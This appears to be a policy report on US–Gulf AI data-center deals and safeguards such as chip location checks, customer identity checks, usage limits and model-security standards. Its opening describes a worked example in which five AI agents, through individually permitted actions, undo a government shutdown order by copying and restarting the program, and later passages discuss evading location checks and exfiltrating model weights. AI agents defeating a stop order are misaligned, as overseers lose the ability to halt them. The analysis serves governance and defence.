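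In the worked example, a government has just stopped a high-risk autonomous military program, but five AI agents still run the data center. One plans and sets priorities, one schedules jobs, one handles cyber defense, one manages identities, and one restarts critical services that fail. Because of an emergency, four different offices have each approved one extra power. The agents have fixed permissions. They do not learn, scheme or talk to each other, and they affect one another only through shared records.

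Two sequences of permitted actions undo the stop. In one, the scheduler marks the program as critical and makes a standby copy. The order covered only the copies on record when the government issued it, so the restart agent can start the new one. In the other, the planner marks the program as critical and the cyber-defense agent flags that the official who gave the order is not on the approved list. That flag cancels the order, and the restart agent brings back the original program.

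No agent can defeat the stop alone, but Sahoo and Shenk count 10 groups that can, out of 31 possible groups of one to five agents. None of the four emergency powers is enough by itself either, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. An inspector who started from the normal state and checked each agent and each power separately would find nothing wrong. If a flag remains from an earlier audit, the second sequence needs two agents instead of three.

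With independent monitoring and a separate way to log in, officials in the example can see the program running and stop it again, but the restart agent can bring it back every time. Stopping it for good requires limiting the power to restart programs, which can also delay legitimate services when the central registry is down.

The argument is sound for the system it describes, and anyone can check it because the example has only 36 reachable states. Sahoo and Shenk worked it out by hand, without running any code or testing real AI agents. They invented the rules, including the one that cancels a flagged official's order. Without that rule, the standby copy still defeats the stop, and real data center software restarts services automatically in a similar way. But the example has no deadlines, so it demonstrates only a first step toward capture. Sahoo and Shenk make no claim about how often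 this happens or about political outcomes.

For the Gulf deals, much depends on whose orders count as lawful. Sahoo and Shenk's definition also covers a regulator acting on a compute provider, so it could apply to an American official who tries to stop a forbidden job at G42. If the ruler is the lawful authority and every agent obeys him, there is no capture under their definition. Davidson and colleagues fear this kind of complete obedience, so a data center can pass Sahoo and Shenk's test and still serve a dictator well.

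### The case for partnership

Defenders of the deals, including the Middle East Institute in a report from before the 2026 war, argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centers in any case and that China will supply them if the United States doesn't. Huawei opened a cloud data center in Riyadh in 2023, and Malaysia has used Huawei's chips with the Chinese model DeepSeek. A Gulf network built on American chips would be a third center of the world's computing, after the United States and China, and would depend on American companies for parts, software and customers. That dependence would give Washington influence that it would not have over a Chinese-built site.

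The institute also thinks the United States needs the Gulf's energy. The six Gulf states generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would use about 6% of that. Allies such as Canada, Norway and Australia could host more data centers, but the institute doubts that they could meet demand on their own. It thinks those alliances are strong enough to survive if some of the work goes elsewhere. It wants conditions on the users, the staff and the location of the chips.

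On this view, Abu Dhabi is a landlord rather than an AI power, and the frightening scenarios are wrong to treat it as one. Its tenants have most of the capacity, the passwords, the researchers and the models. If Abu Dhabi seized the chips, it would lose its tenants, its supply of new chips and probably American military protection. The deals also give its rulers more to lose by helping China or turning on their partners.

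This is a strong argument against the fear that a Gulf state will overtake the American laboratories. It is weaker against concerns about surveillance, because surveillance needs few chips and the government would lose no tenants if nobody outside found out.

Washington may be able to demand more from the Gulf states without driving them to Beijing, because China doesn't yet seem able to offer them an equally good alternative. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei AI data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 77,000 H100-equivalents, and the Middle East Institute itself says that China can't yet supply gigawatt-scale sites abroad. But the institute argues that China may catch up within a few years, and that the United States should use the time to tie the region to its own technology.

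The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes another alternative, in which a coalition of democracies pools its sites, power, capital and supply chains. It points out that computing equipment makes up most of a data center's cost and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor save little. Cheap power also saves little. If Abu Dhabi's electricity cost 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site would save about $260 million a year, under 4% of its annual capital cost, spread over five years. The Gulf's main advantage is speed, and the companies may not wait for a coalition.

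### The larger concentration in the United States

American companies and the US government could do most of what critics fear from the Gulf, with far more compute. Epoch AI expects a single site planned for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. That is twice as many as all of Stargate UAE. American laboratories also have the best models and the people who train them, so they could use exclusive access or a secret loyalty in ways that G42 could not.

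Amodei ranks democracies as a greater danger than Gulf-style states for similar reasons. Democracies have rules that keep armies and spies from being used against citizens, but those rules work partly because breaking them takes many people, and AI tools need only a few. Amodei also notes that AI companies could influence the millions who use their products every day, though much of what an AI autocracy would require is illegal for a company.

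An American president or chief executive faces courts, elections, a free press and competitors, while an Emirati or Saudi ruler faces almost none of these. These checks work best against abuses that take years, because opponents have time to expose them and respond through elections or lawsuits. They would help less against a sudden seizure of power.

The concentration of compute in America also doesn't make the Gulf sites safe. Moving a gigawatt of compute from Texas to Abu Dhabi would slightly reduce the American share of the world's total, but the American company would still direct the chips, and a second government would gain the power to stop them or try to take them. This would create more opportunities for misuse without reducing concentration much. Leasing the compute to G42 for its own use would do more to spread control, but it would give that control to a ruler who can't be voted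 out.

### Where the two sides disagree on facts

The dispute is partly about values, such as how much worse it is for a monarch to have this power than for an elected president or a company. Much of the rest depends on facts that someone could establish.

The most useful thing to find out is who holds the administrator passwords in Abu Dhabi. If G42's staff have them as well as the American operators, there is no good case for treating the UAE as only a landlord.

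Critics and defenders also disagree about how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Those who worry mainly about new weapons or a contest between great powers will care about the frontier, where Gulf states are well behind and likely to stay there. Older and openly available models, and the chips that Humain and G42 already own, are more relevant to the safety of dissidents in Riyadh. Epoch AI projects that developers will have released about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. The first phase could train a model of that size in 12 days.

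The danger that a ruler could govern without human officials and soldiers depends on how soon AI can do their jobs. Useful evidence would include a ministry that replaces most of its staff with AI, a police force that acts on AI decisions without human review, or an army that buys autonomous weapons under one person's command. These would be stronger evidence than another gigawatt of computing capacity, because a ruler with many chips and a large human army still needs the army's consent.

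Finally, the case for partnership depends on what Huawei can deliver abroad. A Chinese-built site of several hundred megawatts in the Gulf would show that governments there can now get large amounts of compute even if the United States refuses to sell them chips. Until such a site exists, the United States can set strict terms without much risk of losing the region to China.

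## Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

If Washington can set strict terms for Gulf deals, someone has to decide which terms are worth having. A useful safeguard addresses a specific danger, and someone would notice if it failed. Most available safeguards are good at detecting missing chips but much worse at detecting misuse of chips that are where they should be.

### Why governments can control compute at all

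Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are easier to control for four reasons. Large AI sites are easy to detect because they need huge buildings and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. And a handful of companies dominate chip design, chipmaking and chipmaking equipment.

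These properties have limits. A satellite can find a data center but can't show what its chips are computing, so governments need the owner's records, which raises privacy concerns. A regulator that collects these records becomes a target for spies. The compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The main limit of compute controls in the Gulf is that some harms need very little compute. Reading everything the UAE's residents say and write would take about 2,500 H100-equivalents, so controls designed for hundreds of thousands of chips would miss it.

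### Identity checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who is paying to use its chips, how many they use and for how long. Governments can therefore use providers as intermediaries, much as they require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such checks would work. The provider collects a customer's registration, owners, executives and intended use, and compares the names with US sanctions and export lists. In high-risk cases, it also traces ownership through corporate records. An auditor can then check whether the order fits the customer's business, so a biology laboratory that wanted an unusual amount of computing would need to explain why.

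The provider can also add up what each customer has used:

compute = peak speed per chip × share of peak reached × seconds × number of chips

A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 90 days at a fifth of their 8-bit speed would use about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in former US reporting rules.

Part of this is already law. A provider has to know who owns its customers to obey the November cap on computing for Chinese customers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes. A broader duty to identify all foreign customers is still a proposal, which the Commerce Department published in January 2024 as a draft rule for American cloud providers.

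Identity checks are fairly cheap for providers, but someone has to verify that providers do them properly. BIS has too little money and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, a system that doesn't exist yet.

A determined customer can hide behind a front company or split its work among several providers. Signs of this would include supposedly unrelated accounts that share a payment source or start and stop work at the same times, but providers would have to compare records to see them.

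Identity checks also depend on the provider's willingness to refuse customers. Microsoft might turn away an Emirati agency, but Core42 belongs to a group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser and seems very unlikely to report the country's security services to Washington. It has much more reason to report a Chinese company, so the checks guard against diversion better than they guard against repression.

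### Reports of very large training runs

Developers can report training runs above a certain size to officials, which addresses the danger that a state secretly trains its own frontier model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required such reports from American companies for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order also covered foreign customers of cloud services, and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

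The European Union still has a requirement of this kind. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. The law covers models offered in the EU, so it would not apply to one that Abu Dhabi trained for its own police.

Filing a report takes little effort, though developers dislike revealing their plans. Developers can easily avoid the reporting threshold by starting from someone else's model, as the makers of K2 Think did. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly, since the first phase of Stargate UAE could complete 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

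Electricity use may expose an unreported training run. Training draws fairly steady power for weeks, while a chatbot's power use rises and falls with its users' daily activity. The difference is less clear at a site that does both. In Abu Dhabi, the government that might be hiding the run also owns the electricity supplier, so an inspector would want a separate meter.

### Chips that report their location

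Location checks address chip smuggling. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A landmark in Abu Dhabi could use such a reply to show that a chip is not in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

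Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo, is harder to rule out. Its mainland is only a little over 200 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a delay of 3 milliseconds would not exclude it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies chips near the borders of controlled countries as a case that needs unusually high accuracy.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, and the network would serve many other sites.

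An evader can slow a chip's replies to hide its location, use unusually fast private cables to make it seem closer, or take over a landmark. The check also works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it can't track chips in transit. The clearest sign of trouble is a chip that never replies or stops replying, though it may just be broken.

Estimates of how soon this could work have shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the approach highly feasible but estimated it would take two to four years. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald thought a year or so would be enough. By then Nvidia had built a version that estimates location from the delay to its own servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia describes the software as an optional service for monitoring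 a data center's chips, so it won't catch many smugglers, because the chips' owner can decline to install it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

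Chip tracking may soon be mandatory. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and would have the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. The House had not yet voted at the time of their report.

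In June, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) had offered the House detailed wording for such a law. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data center chips. Location checks based on signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits or a statement by an American company that it still has all its chips. The department could choose different methods for different countries. The amendment would not direct it to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chips.

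Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes a similar March version for requiring "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. Avellar and Grunewald describe a case in which prosecutors allege that people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, prepared for inspections by replacing servers they had sent to China with dummies carrying copied serial numbers. A dummy would pass a quick look, but it couldn't sign a reply with the missing chip's key.

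### Security standards for hosted models

A developer that installs its model in a foreign data center needs to stop the host from copying it. In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, proposed five levels of protection for models. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable governments even when stealing the model is their top priority. A host state can get into the building and put pressure on the staff, so a developer that installs its model in Abu Dhabi should aim for one of the highest levels. RAND expected the highest level to take years of further investment to reach.

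The developer normally enforces these standards through its contract. G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment follows Commerce Department and BIS guidelines (press release in AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). In February 2026, G42 announced an "intent to develop and implement" a stronger version (The National, 2026). Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* lists staff screening, access controls, continuous logs and cryptographic tracking of how customers use the chips.

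Outsiders can't judge whether this is enough. The Middle East Institute points out that the Commerce Department has never published the security and reporting terms of its 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, and recommends that it do so. Publishing the terms would help other buyers plan and let independent experts look for gaps.

The safeguards mostly require staff and cause inconvenience, such as two people having to approve any access to the model. The protection is most likely to fail through insiders or physical tampering, and the failure might never be noticed, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Developers often watch for large outgoing transfers, but a busy site sends out a lot of data anyway. If a million AI agents each write 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the site sends out 200 megabytes a second. A model with a trillion parameters stored at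 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, and the site normally sends out that much data every 83 minutes. A thief whose copy made up 1% of that traffic would need about six days to send it all. Limiting outgoing data therefore protects a site used only for training much better than one that serves the public.

### Limits on the state-backed firm's own use

A usage limit caps the share of a campus that the state-backed firm may use itself. It is meant to keep the state from training frontier models while letting it earn rent. The UAE's reported 2025 quota included such a limit, with a fifth reserved for G42, but that limit is no longer in force. Qatar's agreement still has one for Qai.

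These limits count the chips a firm receives, which is a poor measure of how much computing it uses. A limit on use would need regular audits of the provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest such audits if BIS caps how much computing foreign clouds can sell to customers outside the United States. They consider the audits relatively intrusive because the records reveal a company's customers.

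A firm could evade the limit by using a subsidiary's account or by leaving jobs out of the logs. Comparing the logs with metered electricity use would expose this. If the logs account for 200 megawatts and the computers draw 260, the unexplained 60 megawatts could be running about 30,000 Blackwell chips.

A limit of one-fifth is also generous. On a 1-gigawatt campus, it would be about 100,000 chips, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months. The limit would have to be about 3% to keep a state from training such a model in less than a year.

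### Review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review even a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. It can negotiate conditions, such as keeping the investor's staff out of certain meetings, and the president can block a deal. These powers address the risk that a fund like MGX could learn a developer's secrets or influence its decisions.

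CFIUS review is long established in law and costs the parties little. The filing fee is at most $300,000, although legal fees and months of delay add to the cost. The review largely excludes purely passive stakes and usually does not cover ordinary leases of computing time, so an investor may gain more influence by leasing computing time to a developer than by owning its shares. A breach would come to light, if at all, when a competitor seemed to know about plans it should not have seen.

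Washington also has a reason to go easy on these investors, because it is seeking their money while judging whether that money is safe to accept. Under the 2025 framework with the UAE, Emirati companies will invest more in American data centers, in line with the administration's "America First Investment Policy", according to mohamedbinzayed.ae.

### International agreements

An agreement among governments could set rules for everyone, including the United States, but no agreement so far limits compute. According to the UAE Embassy, the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026, joining an American-led group that includes Japan, South Korea, Israel and the Netherlands. The declaration covers supply chains among friendly countries, and its members have no inspectors to check one another's data centers.

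Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30, 2026. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators would have to decide whether the independent checks include data centers. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, but the UAE, which has the larger campus, doesn't and would have to join separately.

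Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on what governments declare. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected the sites countries reported, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. It later began to consider all the information it had about a country. For compute, this would mean comparing declared sites with records of chip sales, satellite images and power use. Chips are easier to hide than a large data center, so the sales records would probably matter most.

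### Which safeguards are in force

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | Law | Contract or promise | Proposal | Who it mainly constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | US rule on large Chinese-owned customers | Microsoft's agreement with G42 | Checks on all foreign cloud customers | Cloud providers, including Core42 |
| Training-run reports | EU rule for models offered there | None published for the Gulf campuses | Rules across countries | AI developers |
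| Location checks | No general requirement | Nvidia's optional software | US defense bill | Owners of chips outside the United States |
| Security of hosted models | Unpublished conditions in some export licenses | Developers' leases, G42's framework | A public standard | Host state and American operator |
| Usage limits | None for listed buyers in the UAE | Qatar's ceiling | Caps on sales by foreign clouds | State-backed firm |
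| Investment review | CFIUS | Conditions agreed with investors | None needed for the basic power | Gulf investors |
| International agreement | None on compute | Pax Silica | Manchester Compact | Every government that signs, including Washington |

### The host's objection

Based on the last column, Gulf governments can fairly complain that they must let foreigners count their chips and question their customers, while American companies with far more compute face much less scrutiny. Huizenga's amendment explicitly exempts chips in the United States from its requirements. An American company abroad could satisfy them by vouching for its own chips. G42 could do that only if it became American or if the Secretary of Commerce found it reliable.

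Monitoring could also expose Emirati secrets. G42's planned system would track use down to the token, and any intelligence service would be interested in a log of how much each ministry used and when. A registry of every chip's location could be even more dangerous in a country that Iran has been bombing.

These safeguards also don't protect the host from changes in US policy. EconoTimes reported that on November 20, 2026, President Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries." He gave no details and had not briefed his officials, and three days later the Commerce Department announced the agreement with Qatar. Anyone investing $38 billion in a campus would want protection from such surprises. The defense bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which would restrain the president but mean that the host had to satisfy Congress as well.

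Washington's best answer is that the checks exist to stop smuggling to China, and that hardware is harder to smuggle from an American site. The second claim is doubtful, since the defendants in the Super Micro case include an executive of an American company. The objection is even stronger when the concern is misuse of power, because the companies with the best models are in the United States.

This is a reason to make some of the inspections mutual, not to drop them. An Emirati fund that invests in a Texas data center could ask for the same auditor there, and the UAE could ask for notice before the United States cuts off parts.

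### Conditions for a 1-gigawatt campus

Suppose a state-backed firm owns a campus of 500,000 Blackwell chips, and an American AI developer rents 400,000 of them. At the price G42 probably paid for its first chips, about $50,000 each, the whole set costs $25 billion. A reasonable first draft of the conditions would be:

1. A joint registry lists every chip. Each one must answer a location check within 30 days of clearing customs and every day after that. An auditor also examines 300 randomly chosen chips each quarter, at 48 hours' notice.
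2. The developer alone holds the passwords and encryption keys for its part of the site, and keeps the master keys abroad.
3. The owner uses at most 100,000 chips, in a separate building with its own network and electricity meter. They arrive in four yearly batches, each of which depends on a clean audit.
4. Both companies identify the owners of their large customers. The logs record customers and quantities but not the content of their work.
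5. Both governments receive 30 days' notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whoever carries it out.
6. Neither company may cut off the other without 90 days' notice, except in an emergency. Washington promises a year of spare parts if it stops new sales.
7. If the developer leaves early, it pays a year of the chips' cost. The owner may lease the empty capacity only to an operator that both governments approve.
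8. The two companies jointly pay the auditor, who reports to both governments and applies the same checks at an American site in which the owner has invested.

A new administration in Washington might abolish the export rule behind these conditions, much as the July 2026 rule weakened the security terms of G42's 2025 licenses. The draft therefore also puts the conditions in the contract, so that they survive a change in the rules. The promise of spare parts is weaker, because a company can't bind its government, and a later president could ignore even a written agreement between states.

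A new ruler in the host country might refuse the auditor a visa. Everyone would notice at once, and the developer could lock its part of the site from abroad while Washington withheld the next batch of chips. But if this happened after two years, the owner would already have 50,000 chips that nobody abroad could take back. Delivery in batches halves the number of chips the ruler has for training a large model, but it doesn't prevent surveillance, because 50,000 Blackwells are about fifty times as many as surveillance requires.

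If 5,000 chips worth $250 million were diverted on the way from the airport, the location checks couldn't track them, but the registry would show them as overdue after 30 days. That would be fast by current standards. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024 and sent agents to the site in June 2025.

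If the thieves instead replace installed chips with dummies, the daily checks should expose them. Should someone find a way to fake the replies, the random inspections provide a second chance. With 1% of the chips missing, the chance of finding at least one dummy among 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 500 chips are missing, the chance of detection drops to 26%, and the auditor would need to examine about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper variant in which the owner mails randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. They argue that this would be little trouble because data centers already replace about nine of every 2,000 chips a year. But that rate comes from older Nvidia models. Current systems mount several chips on one board in a liquid-cooled rack, so removing one also stops the chips around it.

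Suppose the developer ends its tenancy after two years because it has found cheaper computing elsewhere. If the owner holds title to the chips, it now has 400,000 of them sitting idle. They cost $20 billion, or about $333 million a month over five years. An owner losing that much each month would press hard to have its usage limit lifted, and Washington might agree to keep its partner happy.

The exit payment of $4 billion covers those costs for a year while the owner looks for an approved tenant. Without it, the owner would probably drop the usage limit the first time a building sat empty. The developer will resist the clause because it makes leaving expensive. A startup might not have $4 billion when it leaves, so the owner should ask for a bank guarantee when the lease begins.
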